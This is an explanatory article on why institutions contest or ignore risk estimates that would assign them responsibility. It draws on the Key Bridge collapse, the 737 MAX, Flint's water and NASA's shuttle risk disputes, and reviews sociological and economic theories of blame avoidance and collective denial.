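# Why institutions resist risk measurements that assign responsibility

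## How a risk measurement assigns responsibility

A risk measurement is a number, with a stated method, for how likely a harm is, how large it would be, or how much of it has already occurred. Engineers measure the risks of bridges and aircraft, statisticians those of hospitals, and analysts those of bank portfolios, and researchers have recently started to measure those of AI systems. When a measurement shows that a danger is larger than an institution has said, it often also shows who should have acted. In March 2024 the container ship *Dali* lost power and knocked down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six construction workers. A year later, federal investigators calculated that the bridge's yearly chance of such a collapse had been almost 30 times the accepted limit. The owner had never made that calculation. When a measurement shows who should have acted, the people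 in charge have a reason to dislike it whether or not it is right. The question is whether institutions resist measurements for that reason and, if so, how anyone could tell.

Resistance here means contesting, discounting or withholding a measurement because of who would be held accountable, regardless of its accuracy. A sound objection would hold no matter whom the measurement favoured. The two can be hard for outsiders to tell apart, because managers who want to avoid accountability and managers who have found a mistake will both criticise the method.

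### What goes into the number

A widely cited definition of risk comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They treat a risk as a set of triplets,

$$R = \{\langle s_i, p_i, x_i \rangle\},$$

where $s_i$ is a scenario (something that could go wrong), $p_i$ is its likelihood and $x_i$ is the damage it would do. Engineers often boil a scenario down to one figure by multiplying the probability per year by the damage, which gives an expected loss per year, as TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* explains. Kaplan and Garrick also remark that risk depends on what one does, on what one knows and on what one does not know. Because it depends on what somebody does, a risk figure is already partly about somebody's conduct. And because it depends on knowledge, two competent analysts can honestly arrive at different figures for the same bridge.

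The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, set out the Baltimore calculation in *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025). The method comes from the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO), which publishes guidance for bridge engineers:

$$AF = N \times PA \times PG \times PC \times PF$$

$AF$ is the annual frequency of collapse. $N$ is the number of ships a year that could hit a given pier, $PA$ the probability that a ship goes off course, $PG$ the probability that an off-course ship hits the pier, $PC$ the probability that the bridge then collapses, and $PF$ an adjustment for anything that shields the pier. The NTSB added the results for the four piers that held the spans over the channel and got 0.002921, or about 1 in 340 a year. The limit for a bridge of this importance is 0.0001, or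 1 in 10,000. The two piers beside the shipping channel accounted for about 98% of the total.

A critic could dispute much of this calculation, since the chance that a ship goes off course is surely hard to estimate. But the inputs are multiplied together, so to bring the result under the limit, the critic would have to show that the NTSB got one of them wrong by a factor of nearly 30, or several of them wrong in the same direction.

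Accountability here means having to explain, pay for or correct a harm. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. Bovens traces the word to bookkeeping, and to William I's demand in 1085 that England's property holders render a count of what they possessed.

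### Four ways a number moves accountability

The chapter *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Olsen as saying that accountability involves establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, and applying standards to conduct. A risk measurement can help with any of these tasks, and it does so in roughly four ways.

A risk measurement can assign responsibility most directly by proving that someone knew about the risk. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety directive on 7 November and finished a risk analysis on 3 December. According to a congressional committee statement reported by FlightGlobal, the analysis concluded that the aircraft's design flaw could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if it was not corrected. The FAA grounded the aircraft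 only after a second crash, in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019) describes how the public learned of the analysis at a House hearing in December 2019. The House Transportation Committee staff later titled a section of their report "TARAM Risk Analysis: Who Knew?", using the FAA's name for the method. The analysis rules out the defence that nobody had considered the possibility of another crash, although it does not show that the FAA expected one within months, because the estimate assumed that the flaw would never be fixed.

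A lawyer might conclude that it is safer not to measure. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, put hypothetical cases to almost 500 people eligible for jury service and found that they awarded punitive damages more often when the company had weighed risk against cost beforehand. They also awarded more when the company's analysis had put a higher value on safety, because they used that value as an anchor. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, replied that this was unsurprising after the controversy over the Ford Pinto, in which Ford had rejected an eleven-dollar safety change based on a cost-benefit analysis. Survey respondents are not a jury, but the incentive to avoid measuring seems real. However, not measuring offers little protection when the measurement was easy to make. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told reporters that the owner "could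 have known and should have known" the Key Bridge figure, as Construction Dive reported.

Comparing an institution with its peers can assign responsibility without proof that anyone knew about the risk. The mortality figures at Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust, drew attention because they were high compared with those of other hospitals. In the bridge case, the NTSB asked the 30 owners of 68 other ageing bridges to do the same calculation, and published each answer in its *Summary of Bridge Owner Responses to Safety Recommendations H-25-3 and H-25-4*. By late November 2025 the owners had found 22 bridges to be under the limit and 14 over it, and were still working on the other 32. Comparison can also excuse an institution. When the NTSB first looked, it found a recent assessment for only four of 72 comparable bridges, so the Maryland Transportation Authority, which owned the Key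 Bridge, had neglected something that nearly every other owner had neglected too.

A measurement can also attribute harm to a cause that someone controls. Different parties largely control the different factors in the collapse formula. Ports and shipping companies mostly determine how many ships pass and how big they are, the Coast Guard regulates how they sail, and the Army Corps of Engineers maintains the channel. The bridge owner is responsible for the strength of the piers and the structures that shield them. Each party has a reason to emphasize the factors that others control. In its reply to the NTSB's final report, the Maryland Transportation Authority (2025) attributed the collapse to the "sole fault of the DALI" and the negligence of the ship's owners and operators, and noted that ships had grown while maritime regulations had not kept pace. The final report, *Contact of Containership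 Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), identifies a blackout from a loose wire as the probable cause of the strike. It also lists the lack of protective measures as contributing to the collapse and the deaths, and says the authority could have put such measures in place had it done the recommended assessment.

A risk measurement can oblige an institution to explain itself without making it pay. The figure has led to questions that the bridge's owner had to answer, and it has helped to start work on other bridges, but the state of Maryland received a $2.25 billion settlement from the ship's owner and manager, according to CBS News' *Civil trial delayed for remaining claims in Baltimore's Key Bridge collapse*. CBS News' *Dali owner fights negligence, liability claims with Maryland's Key Bridge trial approaching* reports that the judge in the remaining civil case ruled that the parties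 could not use the NTSB's final report as evidence.

The remaining way is the most mechanical: the number crosses a limit, and a rule then requires someone to act.

### An invented bridge

Suppose the law requires the owner of a bridge to close it if its yearly chance of failure exceeds 1 in 10,000. One engineer estimates the chance at 1 in 100,000. The owner does not have to do anything, and if the bridge falls next week, the owner can truthfully say that the best available estimate was a tenth of the legal limit. Then a different engineer studies the bridge and estimates 1 in 100, a hundred times the limit, though the bridge has not changed. Once the owner reads that estimate, the owner is responsible for every day the bridge stays open.

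Waiting does not settle which engineer is right. If the true chance of failure is 1 in 100 a year, the bridge will still get through ten years about 90% of the time ($0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$). If it is 1 in 100,000, the bridge will get through ten years about 99.99% of the time. A decade without an accident therefore favours the lower estimate by a ratio of only about 1.1 to 1, which is almost no evidence, although it will feel like a lot to the owner. NASA's managers and engineers held estimates about this far apart for the space shuttle. When people cannot tell from experience which estimate is right, they have to argue about methods, which gives an interested party many ways to defend the estimate it prefers.

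The limit also distorts which errors matter. If a third engineer revises 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, the estimated danger halves but the owner's duty doesn't change. A revision from 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 11,000 hardly changes the estimated danger, but it crosses the limit, so the bridge reopens. Pressure on analysts is therefore likely to be worst when an estimate is near the limit.

Real limits are often less binding than this one. AASHTO's limit applies to the design of new bridges, and neither AASHTO nor the Federal Highway Administration could require owners of bridges designed before 1991 even to calculate the risk. The NTSB points out that a result above or below the limit does not make it certain whether a bridge will collapse. It urged owners whose bridges exceeded the limit to plan how to reduce the risk, but did not tell them to close the bridges.

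### Forms of resistance

The owner of the hypothetical bridge can avoid the second estimate in several ways. The simplest is to withhold it by leaving it in draft or classifying it as confidential. Never commissioning the study has much the same effect, but it is harder to call resistance because a tight budget or an oversight would explain it equally well. Even withholding an existing estimate is ambiguous evidence of resistance. The FAA kept its crash estimate private for a year, but the delay alone does not show why.

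The owner can instead dispute the method by saying that the engineer assumed weaker steel than the bridge contains, which may be true. Or the owner can offer no argument and keep using a more favorable number. In Flint, Michigan, where lead got into the public water supply, an official task force found that the governor's office kept relying on incorrect information from state agencies despite mounting evidence from outside experts, and changed course only in October 2015 (Michigan Public, *Flint task force report says Gov. Snyder relied on bad information*, 2016). The finding shows that the office discounted outside evidence, but fear of blame may not have been the reason, since governments normally trust their own agencies over outsiders.

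Changing the method or the limit is subtler, because the new result can be accurate under the new rules. Michigan judges a town's water by the 90th percentile of its lead samples, the level that nine in ten results do not exceed. Flint's figure for the second half of 2025 was 6 parts per billion, well within the state's limit of 12 but 3 higher than in the previous six months. The State of Michigan's *Flint water enters 10th year of lead testing compliance* (2026) attributes part of the rise to a larger share of business sites in the sample, some of which have old plumbing and use little water. An official who wanted a lower figure could presumably get one by sampling fewer businesses, without replacing any pipes. In Flint the change went the other way, and the state disclosed it. Sampling fewer businesses for that purpose would be gaming, which means changing what people record, or how they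 classify it, to improve the number without reducing the risk. AASHTO's limit for a "typical" bridge is ten times its limit for a "critical" one, so reclassifying a bridge can do as much for compliance as rebuilding its piers. Reclassification would not have brought the Key Bridge within the limit, because its figure of 0.0029 was about three times even the looser one.

Lastly, the owner can attack the measurer by saying that the second engineer wants the repair contract. If that is true, the owner has good reason to have someone else check the estimate, but not to reject it unchecked, because an engineer who wants the contract may still have measured the steel correctly.

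### Telling resistance from a sound objection

Someone acting in good faith could make any of those moves, though this is less likely for the last one. The four tests used here to help judge whether a move was made in good faith were devised for this reference. They are not an established instrument, and no single test is decisive.

The easiest test to apply is whether the objection appeared only after an adverse estimate. An owner who accepted an engineer's method through ten years of reassuring estimates and only found flaws in the eleventh should explain why they didn't object sooner. But people examine a method more closely when the result affects them, and the errors they find then are still errors. At a board meeting in November 2025, the NTSB reported that the Betsy Ross Bridge in Pennsylvania was over the limit. It later corrected this to the Benjamin Franklin Bridge. Anyone who had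 disputed the Betsy Ross finding that day would have seemed defensive, even though they were right.

Another test is whether the institution would have checked a favourable number as hard as an unfavourable one. Nobody can observe this directly, but how the institution treats the good news it does receive is a decent guide. The Maryland Transportation Authority answered the NTSB partly by noting that its other large crossing, the Bay Bridge, has had annual inspections for over 30 years and is in "safe and satisfactory condition". Inspectors had also found the Key Bridge's structure satisfactory in May 2023, ten months before it fell. Such inspections assess a bridge's condition, not its chance of surviving a collision with a large ship. In fairness, the authority's press statement had to reassure drivers as well as answer investigators.

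The substance of an objection can be judged by whether the critic also checked if the danger was real. An owner who disputes the assumed strength of the steel and then has the steel tested is behaving as someone with a sound objection would. The Maryland authority does rather better on this test. By its own account, it began studying protection for the Bay Bridge in spring 2024, well before the NTSB published any figure, and it is now pursuing a project worth about $177 million. The NTSB confirms that the authority hired a consultant that spring, who found both spans over the limit. The authority's statement disputes fault but not the Key Bridge calculation, and it came when Maryland had strong legal reasons to place all the blame on the ship. The test is unfair to critics without money, however, since an outside academic may be right about a flawed method but unable to pay for tests of the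 steel.

The last test is whether internal records show that people in the institution privately accepted what it denied in public. If the owner's chief engineer writes to a colleague that 1 in 100 sounds about right, while the press office calls the same figure alarmist, little doubt remains. But one engineer's message doesn't establish what a whole institution believed, and such documents mostly emerge through courts and inquiries after something has gone badly wrong, so the cases that have them are not a representative sample. Often the available records don't show what people believed. In the Key Bridge case, the NTSB concluded that the authority "should have been aware" of the recommendation to assess existing bridges, noting that it had sat on a subcommittee for design specifications that cited the guidance. That is good evidence that the authority had the means to know about the recommendation,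 but weaker evidence of what anyone there believed.

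## Theories of why institutions resist unwelcome numbers

The Key Bridge records show that the owner could have worked out the risk, but not why it didn't. Social scientists explain such failures in several ways, which differ mostly over motive. Some describe officials who fear blame, and others describe people who have talked themselves out of believing in a danger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan describes people who examined a danger by the proper procedure and judged it acceptable.

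### Fear of blame and distrust of experts

The anthropologist Mary Douglas argued in *Risk and Blame* (1992) that people everywhere explain misfortune in ways that assign responsibility. When a woman dies, one community will conclude that she broke a taboo, another that a rival's magic killed her, and a third that an outside enemy did. Each explanation implies a response, such as atonement or revenge. Douglas thought that modern industrial societies use the idea of risk for the same purpose, because it sounds neutral and scientific while still letting people argue about who exposed whom to harm. She accepted that the dangers were real and studied how people use them against each other.

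If Douglas is right, how people receive a measurement should depend on who would be blamed if it were accepted, and the people in charge should prefer explanations that blame outsiders. The Maryland authority's insistence on the "sole fault" of the *Dali* is consistent with her theory, but also with an honest belief that the ship was to blame. Almost any argument about a risk is also an argument about blame, so her theory is hard to test unless the blame shifts to someone else while the danger stays the same.

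Theodore Porter, a historian of science, concluded in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that experts adopt strict numerical rules mostly under pressure from powerful outsiders who distrust their judgement. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, developed standard methods of cost-benefit analysis as rival agencies and business interests attacked its projects. Experts who feel secure would rather keep their discretion. In 1853, when a British parliamentary committee considered uniform rules for assessing the solvency of life insurers, leading actuaries objected that the work needed judgement.

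Porter's history suggests that institutions sometimes welcome numbers, because a distrusted official can protect himself by showing that he followed a public formula. The most vulnerable institutions may therefore be the most eager to calculate. The strongest resistance may come from confident professionals who have nothing to hide but don't want outsiders to replace their judgement with a rule. They may also be right that the rule leaves out something important.

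Kent Weaver, a political scientist, gave the standard account of blame avoidance in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986). He argued that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, so politicians usually care more about escaping blame than about winning credit. They keep awkward questions off the agenda, hand decisions to somebody else, find a scapegoat, or act together so that nobody stands out. This implies that an official who loses more from a bad result than he gains from a good one expects to lose by measuring, even when both results are equally likely.

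Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) describes how officials avoid blame. Blame requires people to perceive an avoidable harm and someone responsible for it, so officials can try to change either perception. They can argue that the harm is small or was unavoidable, arrange in advance for a contractor or another agency to hold the responsibility, or follow procedures so closely that they make no personal decision anyone could criticise. A bridge owner who completes every required inspection of the bridge's condition gets some protection this last way, even if none of the inspections considers the risk from ships. If Hood is right, people will probably fight hardest over the method when a number shows harm, and over jurisdiction when it shows who caused the harm.

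### Keeping knowledge out

Steve Rayner, an anthropologist at Oxford, proposed a more basic reason why institutions exclude knowledge. His *Uncomfortable knowledge* (2012) starts from the claim that people and institutions need a simplified, self-consistent version of the world before they can act, so they have to leave out much of what people know, especially whatever contradicts that version. Rayner called what they leave out "uncomfortable knowledge". Breakthrough Journal's *Uncomfortable Knowledge*, an essay published after his death, recounts that he also called it "unknown knowns", meaning things people know but pretend not to, and that he considered some of this exclusion unavoidable.

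Rayner argues that accepting such knowledge may undermine the principles that hold a group together. His example is the Nuer, a cattle-herding people of East Africa whose system of cattle rights would break down if they remembered certain ancestors. But excluding the knowledge may lead to disaster, or to accusations that the institution should have known.

He named four strategies for keeping it out, which the bridge owner from the previous section can illustrate:

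- Denial is a refusal to acknowledge the information or engage with it. The owner doesn't answer the engineer's letters.
- Dismissal acknowledges the information but rejects it as faulty or irrelevant. The owner replies that the formula was meant for new bridges.
- Diversion sets up an activity that draws attention away from the issue. The owner announces a review of the bridge's lighting.
- Displacement means managing a representation of the problem, such as a computer model, in place of the problem. The owner's staff refine the traffic assumptions until the modelled risk falls, and leave the piers alone.

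Rayner took his own cases from science policy. The abstract of a lecture he gave in Colorado, which Pielke (2009) posted in *Steve Rayner Speaking Today at CIRES!*, mentions self-censorship by working groups of the UN's climate panel and campaigners' refusal to consider alternatives to the Kyoto Protocol. The alternatives contradicted the campaigners' plan, but the campaigners had caused no harm that they needed to hide. Unlike blame avoidance, Rayner's theory therefore predicts that an institution will also resist a number that gives no grounds for blaming anyone, and even one that shows a danger to be smaller than the institution believed, if its plans depend on the danger. But the four labels apply to what an institution does with a claim, whether or not the claim is true, so a sound objection to a bad estimate also counts as a dismissal in Rayner's sense.

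The sociologist Linsey McGoey, who edited the journal issue in which Rayner's paper appeared, pays more attention to who benefits from ignorance. In *The Unknowers* (2019) and earlier papers, she treats ignorance as a resource that people can use to deny liability after a disaster, ask for more research money, or defend their authority as experts. Alvesson (2022), in *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations*, also stresses the will not to know, including how people avoid learning things that their jobs require them to judge. He treats their motives as complex, so fear of liability is probably only one of them.

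A study that managers stop after seeing the first results is much better evidence for McGoey's view than a missing study. Jones, who works at NASA, describes a possible case there in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*. An analysis during the Apollo programme put the chance of success below 5%. The agency's administrator felt that the numbers "could do irreparable harm" and ended the work. Jones takes the story from a 1989 magazine article. If the story is accurate, the administrator was protecting the programme from the public's reaction. Later events suggest that the estimate was far too pessimistic, so he may also have had a sound objection to it.

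### How denial spreads through a group

The officials in McGoey's account at least suspect what they are avoiding. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models mathematically how people who each act rationally, and who have all seen the same bad news, could still come to believe a reassuring falsehood together.

In the model, each member of a group decides whether to keep investing effort in a shared project ($e^i = 1$) or stop ($e^i = 0$). The later payoff to member $i$ is

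$$U_2^i = \theta\left[\alpha e^i + (1-\alpha)e^{-i}\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the value of the project, $e^{-i}$ is the average effort of the others, and $1-\alpha$ measures how far each person's fate depends on what the others do. The news is good with probability $q$, in which case $\theta = \theta_H$, and otherwise bad, in which case $\theta = \theta_L$. Effort costs $c$. While they wait for the outcome, people also enjoy hope or suffer dread, so at the time of choosing they value their prospects as

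$$U_1^i = -ce^i + (s+\delta)E_1[U_2^i]$$

where $\delta$ discounts the future and $s$ is the weight of those feelings. A person with $s=0$ has no reason to deceive himself.

Someone who receives bad news can keep it in mind or suppress it at a mental cost $m$. Suppression has limits, because people know their own habits. If a person faces a share $\lambda$ of the bad news that reaches him, then when he remembers good news he can only be confident that it really was good to the degree

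$$r = \frac{q}{q+(1-q)(1-\lambda)}$$

A person who suppresses all bad news has $r = q$, which means that he has learned nothing from the signal.

Suppose that a share $\lambda_{-}$ of the other members face the bad news. The gain from denying it, compared with facing it, is then

$$-m-\delta\left[c-(\delta+s)\alpha\theta_L\right]+\delta s r\left[(1-\alpha)\lambda_{-}\theta_L+\theta_H-\theta_L\right]$$

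The middle term is the loss from investing on a false belief, and the last is the pleasure of hope. Other people's attitudes enter only through $(1-\alpha)\lambda_{-}\theta_L$. If $\theta_L$ is negative, so that pressing on after bad news does damage, the gain from denial rises as more of the others deny, because their mistakes make the truth worse and so harder to face. If $\theta_L$ is positive, the gain falls as more of the others deny, because their optimism, though mistaken, still does some good and makes the truth easier to bear. Bénabou calls this principle "Mutually Assured Delusion".

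When the damage is large enough, the same group with the same news could settle into either realism or denial. This is possible for some range of $s$ if

$$(1-q)(\theta_H-\theta_L)<(1-\alpha)(-\theta_L)$$

The right-hand side is the harm each member suffers from other people's delusions. The left-hand side reflects the motive a person would have for denial regardless of the others.

In an invented example, two partners share a venture equally ($\alpha = 0.5$). It is worth 10 in the good case and −10 in the bad one, and the probability of good news is 0.9. Effort costs 2, $s = 0.6$, $\delta = 1$, and suppressing the news costs almost nothing. The condition holds because 2 is less than 5. If bad news arrives, the first partner's total payoff is as follows.

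| | First partner faces the news | First partner denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Second partner faces it | 0 | −1 |
| Second partner denies it | −8 | −7.2 |

If both partners face the news, they stop and lose nothing more. If only the first denies it, he loses 2 in effort and another 5 from pressing on, but gains only 6 in hope, so denial leaves him worse off. But if the second partner denies the news and presses on, the first will lose 5 whatever he does. If he faces this, he loses another 3 in dread, for a total loss of 8. If he joins in the denial, he loses 2 in effort and 10 from both of them pressing on, but gains 4.8 in hope, for a net loss of 7.2. His hope is now worth less than 6 because a habitual denier can't fully trust his good news. Each partner's denial therefore gives the other a reason to deny, although both would be better off facing the facts.

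Judged before any news arrives, denial also leaves each partner worse off by an average of 1.8. About 60% of that loss comes from cases where the news is good but neither partner can fully believe it. Bénabou therefore thinks organisations have reason to protect whistle-blowers in advance, even though their members will refuse to listen once they have committed their effort to a project.

If the loss were 20 instead of 10, a person whose partner denies the news would get −16 by facing it and −17.8 by denying it, so the denial would end. But Bénabou shows that worse news can also drive a realistic group into denial when its members' fates are more closely tied or the good case looked very likely. He expects denial to be most common in ventures that usually pay off but occasionally fail disastrously, and among people with few ways out. He also expects subordinates to adopt their boss's attitude,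 because the boss's mistakes hurt them more than theirs hurt the boss.

Nobody in Bénabou's model assigns blame, though he counts lawsuits and prosecution among the losses a failed venture can bring. The model shows that reasonable people can fall into sincere collective denial, but not how often they do. When he wrote, his evidence for self-deception came mainly from experiments on individuals, and his evidence on whole organisations came from case studies and inquiry reports.

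### Accepting danger by following the rules

Vaughan's explanation requires neither fear nor wishful thinking. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recounts that she first expected to prove something close to the opposite. The space shuttle *Challenger* had broken up in 1986 because seals called O-rings failed, and a presidential commission described managers who had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to a schedule. Vaughan was writing a book on organisational misconduct and already had a theory that competition and scarcity push organisations to break rules, so NASA looked like an ideal example.

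Vaughan defined misconduct as breaking rules, so she compared the three most controversial alleged violations with NASA's written procedures. In the thirteenth month of the project, she found that all three actions had complied with the rules. The commission had been angry, for instance, that a manager kept "waiving" a launch constraint, which its members took to mean that he ignored it. At NASA, a launch constraint triggered an extra review, and a waiver was the signed document that allowed an exception after that review. The words "acceptable risk" had also alarmed the commission. Vaughan found them in the charts for parts all over the shuttle, because a procedure written before the first flight required engineers to state whether the remaining risks were acceptable. An engineer's memo warning of "catastrophe" had used the official name for a category of failure that covered more than 700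 parts.

Vaughan abandoned her hypothesis and reconstructed the decisions about the booster rockets from 1977 to 1985. Engineers repeatedly found damage to the seals, treated it as a possible sign of danger, analysed it, and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The next successful flight turned that decision into a precedent, and later they accepted slightly worse damage. She called this pattern the normalization of deviance.

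Her explanation has three parts. The first, the production of culture, is that managers and engineers built up a shared belief through these repeated decisions that the damage was acceptable. The second, the culture of production, is that they worked in an agency and a profession where people routinely traded safety against cost and schedule. The third, structural secrecy, is that the organisation obscured how serious the problem was without anyone having to conceal it. For example, day-long arguments over thick packets of charts at the lowest level of review had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes by the top level.

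The best evidence for this account is that the engineers who opposed the final launch had accepted the earlier damage in charts they drew up themselves. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that managers overrode engineers for years. Other parts of her evidence are weaker. Many of the interviews took place after the disaster, when people had a strong reason to say they had followed procedure, and a bureaucracy that requires a signature for each exception will produce records full of compliance. Managers and engineers also held very different estimates of the shuttle's overall chance of failure, even though they agreed about the seals.

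Rayner cited the O-rings as knowledge that one part of NASA had and the decision-makers could not hear. In Vaughan's own account, however, everyone knew about the damage, and their interpretation of it was what mattered. If she is right, passing information upwards more efficiently would not have been enough, because the people at the top would have received the same reassuring interpretation.

Jones remarks that the rules themselves may have been unsatisfactory, and he puts the fundamental error much earlier, in the decision to stop calculating risk. The two accounts are compatible, because if senior officials had removed the number that would have caused alarm, people below them could follow the remaining procedures in good faith. Vaughan later moved some way towards this view, with an argument about blame avoidance by the people at the top. As Jones reports, she argued that blaming middle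 managers had diverted attention from NASA's top administrators, and that the shuttle programme could not have survived public awareness of its real risk.

### Observations that could separate the theories

Officials' private papers can help distinguish between these theories. If officials are avoiding blame, their private estimates should be worse than their public ones. If Bénabou or Vaughan is right, the two should roughly match, because officials believe what they say publicly. However, an official who follows every rule to protect himself, as Hood describes, leaves the same signed forms as one who trusts the rules, and officials who have learned not to ask, as McGoey describes, may leave no papers. The most useful documents are therefore those that show why someone ordered, changed or stopped a study.

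Insiders' decisions about their own money are harder to fake. Bénabou cites research by Cheng and colleagues on mid-level managers who worked in mortgage securitisation before the 2008 crash. These managers were more likely than property lawyers or financial analysts covering other industries to buy a house at the peak of the bubble, and slower to sell as prices fell. People who secretly expected a crash were unlikely to do this, so the finding is evidence against deliberate concealment by those managers. It doesn't show what their superiors thought, or whether the managers were engaged in wishful thinking or had come to see the danger as normal.

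Resistance should also depend on how quickly a danger appears. Vaughan's process works in small steps, so a sudden large increase in danger should interrupt it. If people are avoiding blame, a sudden increase should provoke the strongest resistance, because it leaves them the most to explain. Bénabou's model allows either reaction, depending on how closely the outcomes of the group's members are linked.

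The clearest comparison would change responsibility while leaving the danger the same. Suppose a legislature protects bridge owners from lawsuits and dismissal over past neglect. If the owners objected to the risk estimates because they feared blame, most of their objections should fade. Rayner would expect the objections to persist if the estimates still contradicted the owners' plans, and Vaughan would expect them to persist if the owners' ordinary procedures still classified the risk as acceptable. Sound objections should persist too, so someone would still have to check whether the estimates were right.

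## Inquiry records from safety engineering

An inquiry with access to private papers can often establish what people inside an institution believed, the order of events and who made the decision. It cannot show how common resistance is, because nobody investigates an agency that ignored an alarming estimate and had no accident, or one that accepted the estimate and quietly fixed the problem. Hindsight is also a problem. *Casing Joint Design*, a chapter of the House committee report on the *Challenger* accident, acknowledges that it is always easy to find fault with someone else's work after an accident.

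NASA's record is unusually useful despite these limits, because its managers and critics argued about the same vehicle for years, and the vehicle then flew often enough to show who was closer to the truth.

### Why NASA stopped estimating

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the chance of an accident by combining the failure probabilities of a system's parts. NASA tried it during the Apollo programme, but stopped using it after it gave a chance of success under 5%. Jones says NASA stopped because the administrator feared the numbers, but other accounts give different reasons.

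NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told Congress in March 1986 that the Apollo results were "so pessimistic that we threw away the study", according to *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed* in the Los Angeles Times. *A Brief History of Quantitative Risk Assessment*, in the magazine Resources, reports that NASA's crewed spaceflight office began to develop numerical safety goals in 1969 but never adopted them. The reason given at the time was that managers would not appreciate how uncertain the calculations were. It emerged only after *Challenger*, the article adds, that publishing the early estimates would have threatened the space programme's political survival. Boyer (2018), a NASA risk analyst, writes in a set of slides that the estimated risk "was believed to be too high", which could mean that NASA thought the estimate was wrong or that it found the risk unacceptable.

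Silveira's reason would be a sound objection if the estimate was far too pessimistic, and it probably was, at least for the missions NASA eventually flew. Seven crews set out to land on the Moon, six did, and all seven came home. If each attempt had had a 5% chance of success, the chance of six or more successes would have been about one in ten million. But Jones argues that Apollo's engineers were so careful because they feared the risk. If so, the estimate might have been reasonable for an early design and become wrong because people acted on the danger.

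Even if NASA was right to discard the estimate, that was a poor reason to discard the method. The nuclear industry kept using the method, and improved it after outside experts criticised a 1975 study of reactor safety. NASA's head of Apollo reliability and safety reportedly decided that "Statistics don't count for anything" and that careful design was what reduced risk. Apollo's success then seemed to prove him right.

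### The dispute over the boosters

The question arose again in the 1980s because NASA planned to launch plutonium-powered spacecraft from the shuttle. The White House had to approve such launches, and it used estimates of the odds of a nuclear accident to decide. NASA therefore needed an estimate, and a high one could have stopped a mission.

One of the two solid rocket boosters that lifted the shuttle off the pad seemed the most likely cause of a catastrophe. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's 1986 report on *Challenger*, the physicist Richard Feynman describes a count by Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, who found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. Many of those rockets were new designs whose faults engineers later corrected, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate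 for a mature rocket. With special care NASA might get the rate below 1 in 100, but he thought it probably could not reach 1 in 1,000. Because the shuttle had two boosters, the risk per flight was double the risk per rocket.

Others had made estimates before the accident. The Air Force commissioned one from a contractor, Teledyne Energy Systems, in 1983. The Harvard Crimson's *Mass. Rep. Demands Explanation on Booster* reports its result, citing the Boston Globe. The Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Panel, with members from NASA, the Energy Department and the Pentagon, made another estimate. The last two rows of the table come from Jones's account of NASA's own studies.

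| Who made the estimate | Basis | Chance of booster failure |
|---|---|---|
| Range safety officer | Nearly 2,900 past flights | 1 in 25 per rocket |
| Air Force contractor | Past failures in military and NASA programmes | 1 in 35 per shuttle launch |
| Nuclear safety panel | 1,903 past launches | 1 in 1,000 |
| Study for NASA | Engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA's Johnson Space Center | Engineering judgement | 1 in 100,000 |

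The study for NASA is the most revealing of these because it had collected failure data. It found that such boosters had failed about once in 40 launches, and NASA then "decided to assume" a much lower figure. The Air Force's reviewers complained that the study disregarded its own failure data and assigned risk levels "apparently per sponsor direction" with "no quantitative justification at all". They thought the boosters' history suggested a failure rate of around 1 in 100. That is lower than the newspaper's 1 in 35, though the gap would be smaller if one figure is for a single booster and the other for a launch with two.

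The nuclear safety panel's chairmen told Congress that they had raised the disagreement with NASA several times. One of them, Colonel John Joyce, said that "we couldn't stretch the historical data" as far as 1 in 100,000. The panel's own figure was much lower than the other counts of past failures, so the panel may have stretched the data some way towards NASA's position. The two sides still had not agreed when *Challenger* was destroyed. Another chairman said this was one of many times experts had disagreed about such launches. The chairmen declined to say more because the White House had told them not to speak without permission.

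### NASA's argument that crewed flight was different

According to the Los Angeles Times, Silveira objected that the panel's figure ignored advances in rocket design and the extra safety margins in rockets that carry people. This is reasonable, because a rocket built in 1981 may well be safer than the average rocket launched since the 1950s, and engineers can investigate how much safer.

*An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, an appendix to a National Research Council committee's audit of NASA's methods after the Challenger accident, shows how to estimate the risk of the shuttle's boosters from the record of earlier rockets. It starts from the long-run failure rate for mature solid rockets, which is 1 in 50 for a single rocket or 1 in 25 for a pair. It suggests breaking this rate down by type of failure and then asking how the shuttle's design differs. The joints in the boosters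 had a second O-ring, which pointed to a lower risk than in older rockets, but the shape of their insulation pointed to a higher one. To justify an estimate of 1 in 100,000 this way, NASA would have had to show that its improvements prevented all but one in 4,000 of the failures expected at the 1 in 25 rate.

NASA argued against using numerical probabilities for crewed flight. A 1985 document from the Johnson Space Center stated that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". It added that, because of crewed flight's history of success, crewed programmes used engineering judgement while uncrewed ones used numerical probability. Feynman couldn't tell whether the quoted sentence meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He also found it inconsistent that NASA cited its own history of successes but refused to use the historical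 record of rocket failures. He asked why, if engineering judgement was to replace statistics, the managers' estimate differed so much from their engineers' judgement.

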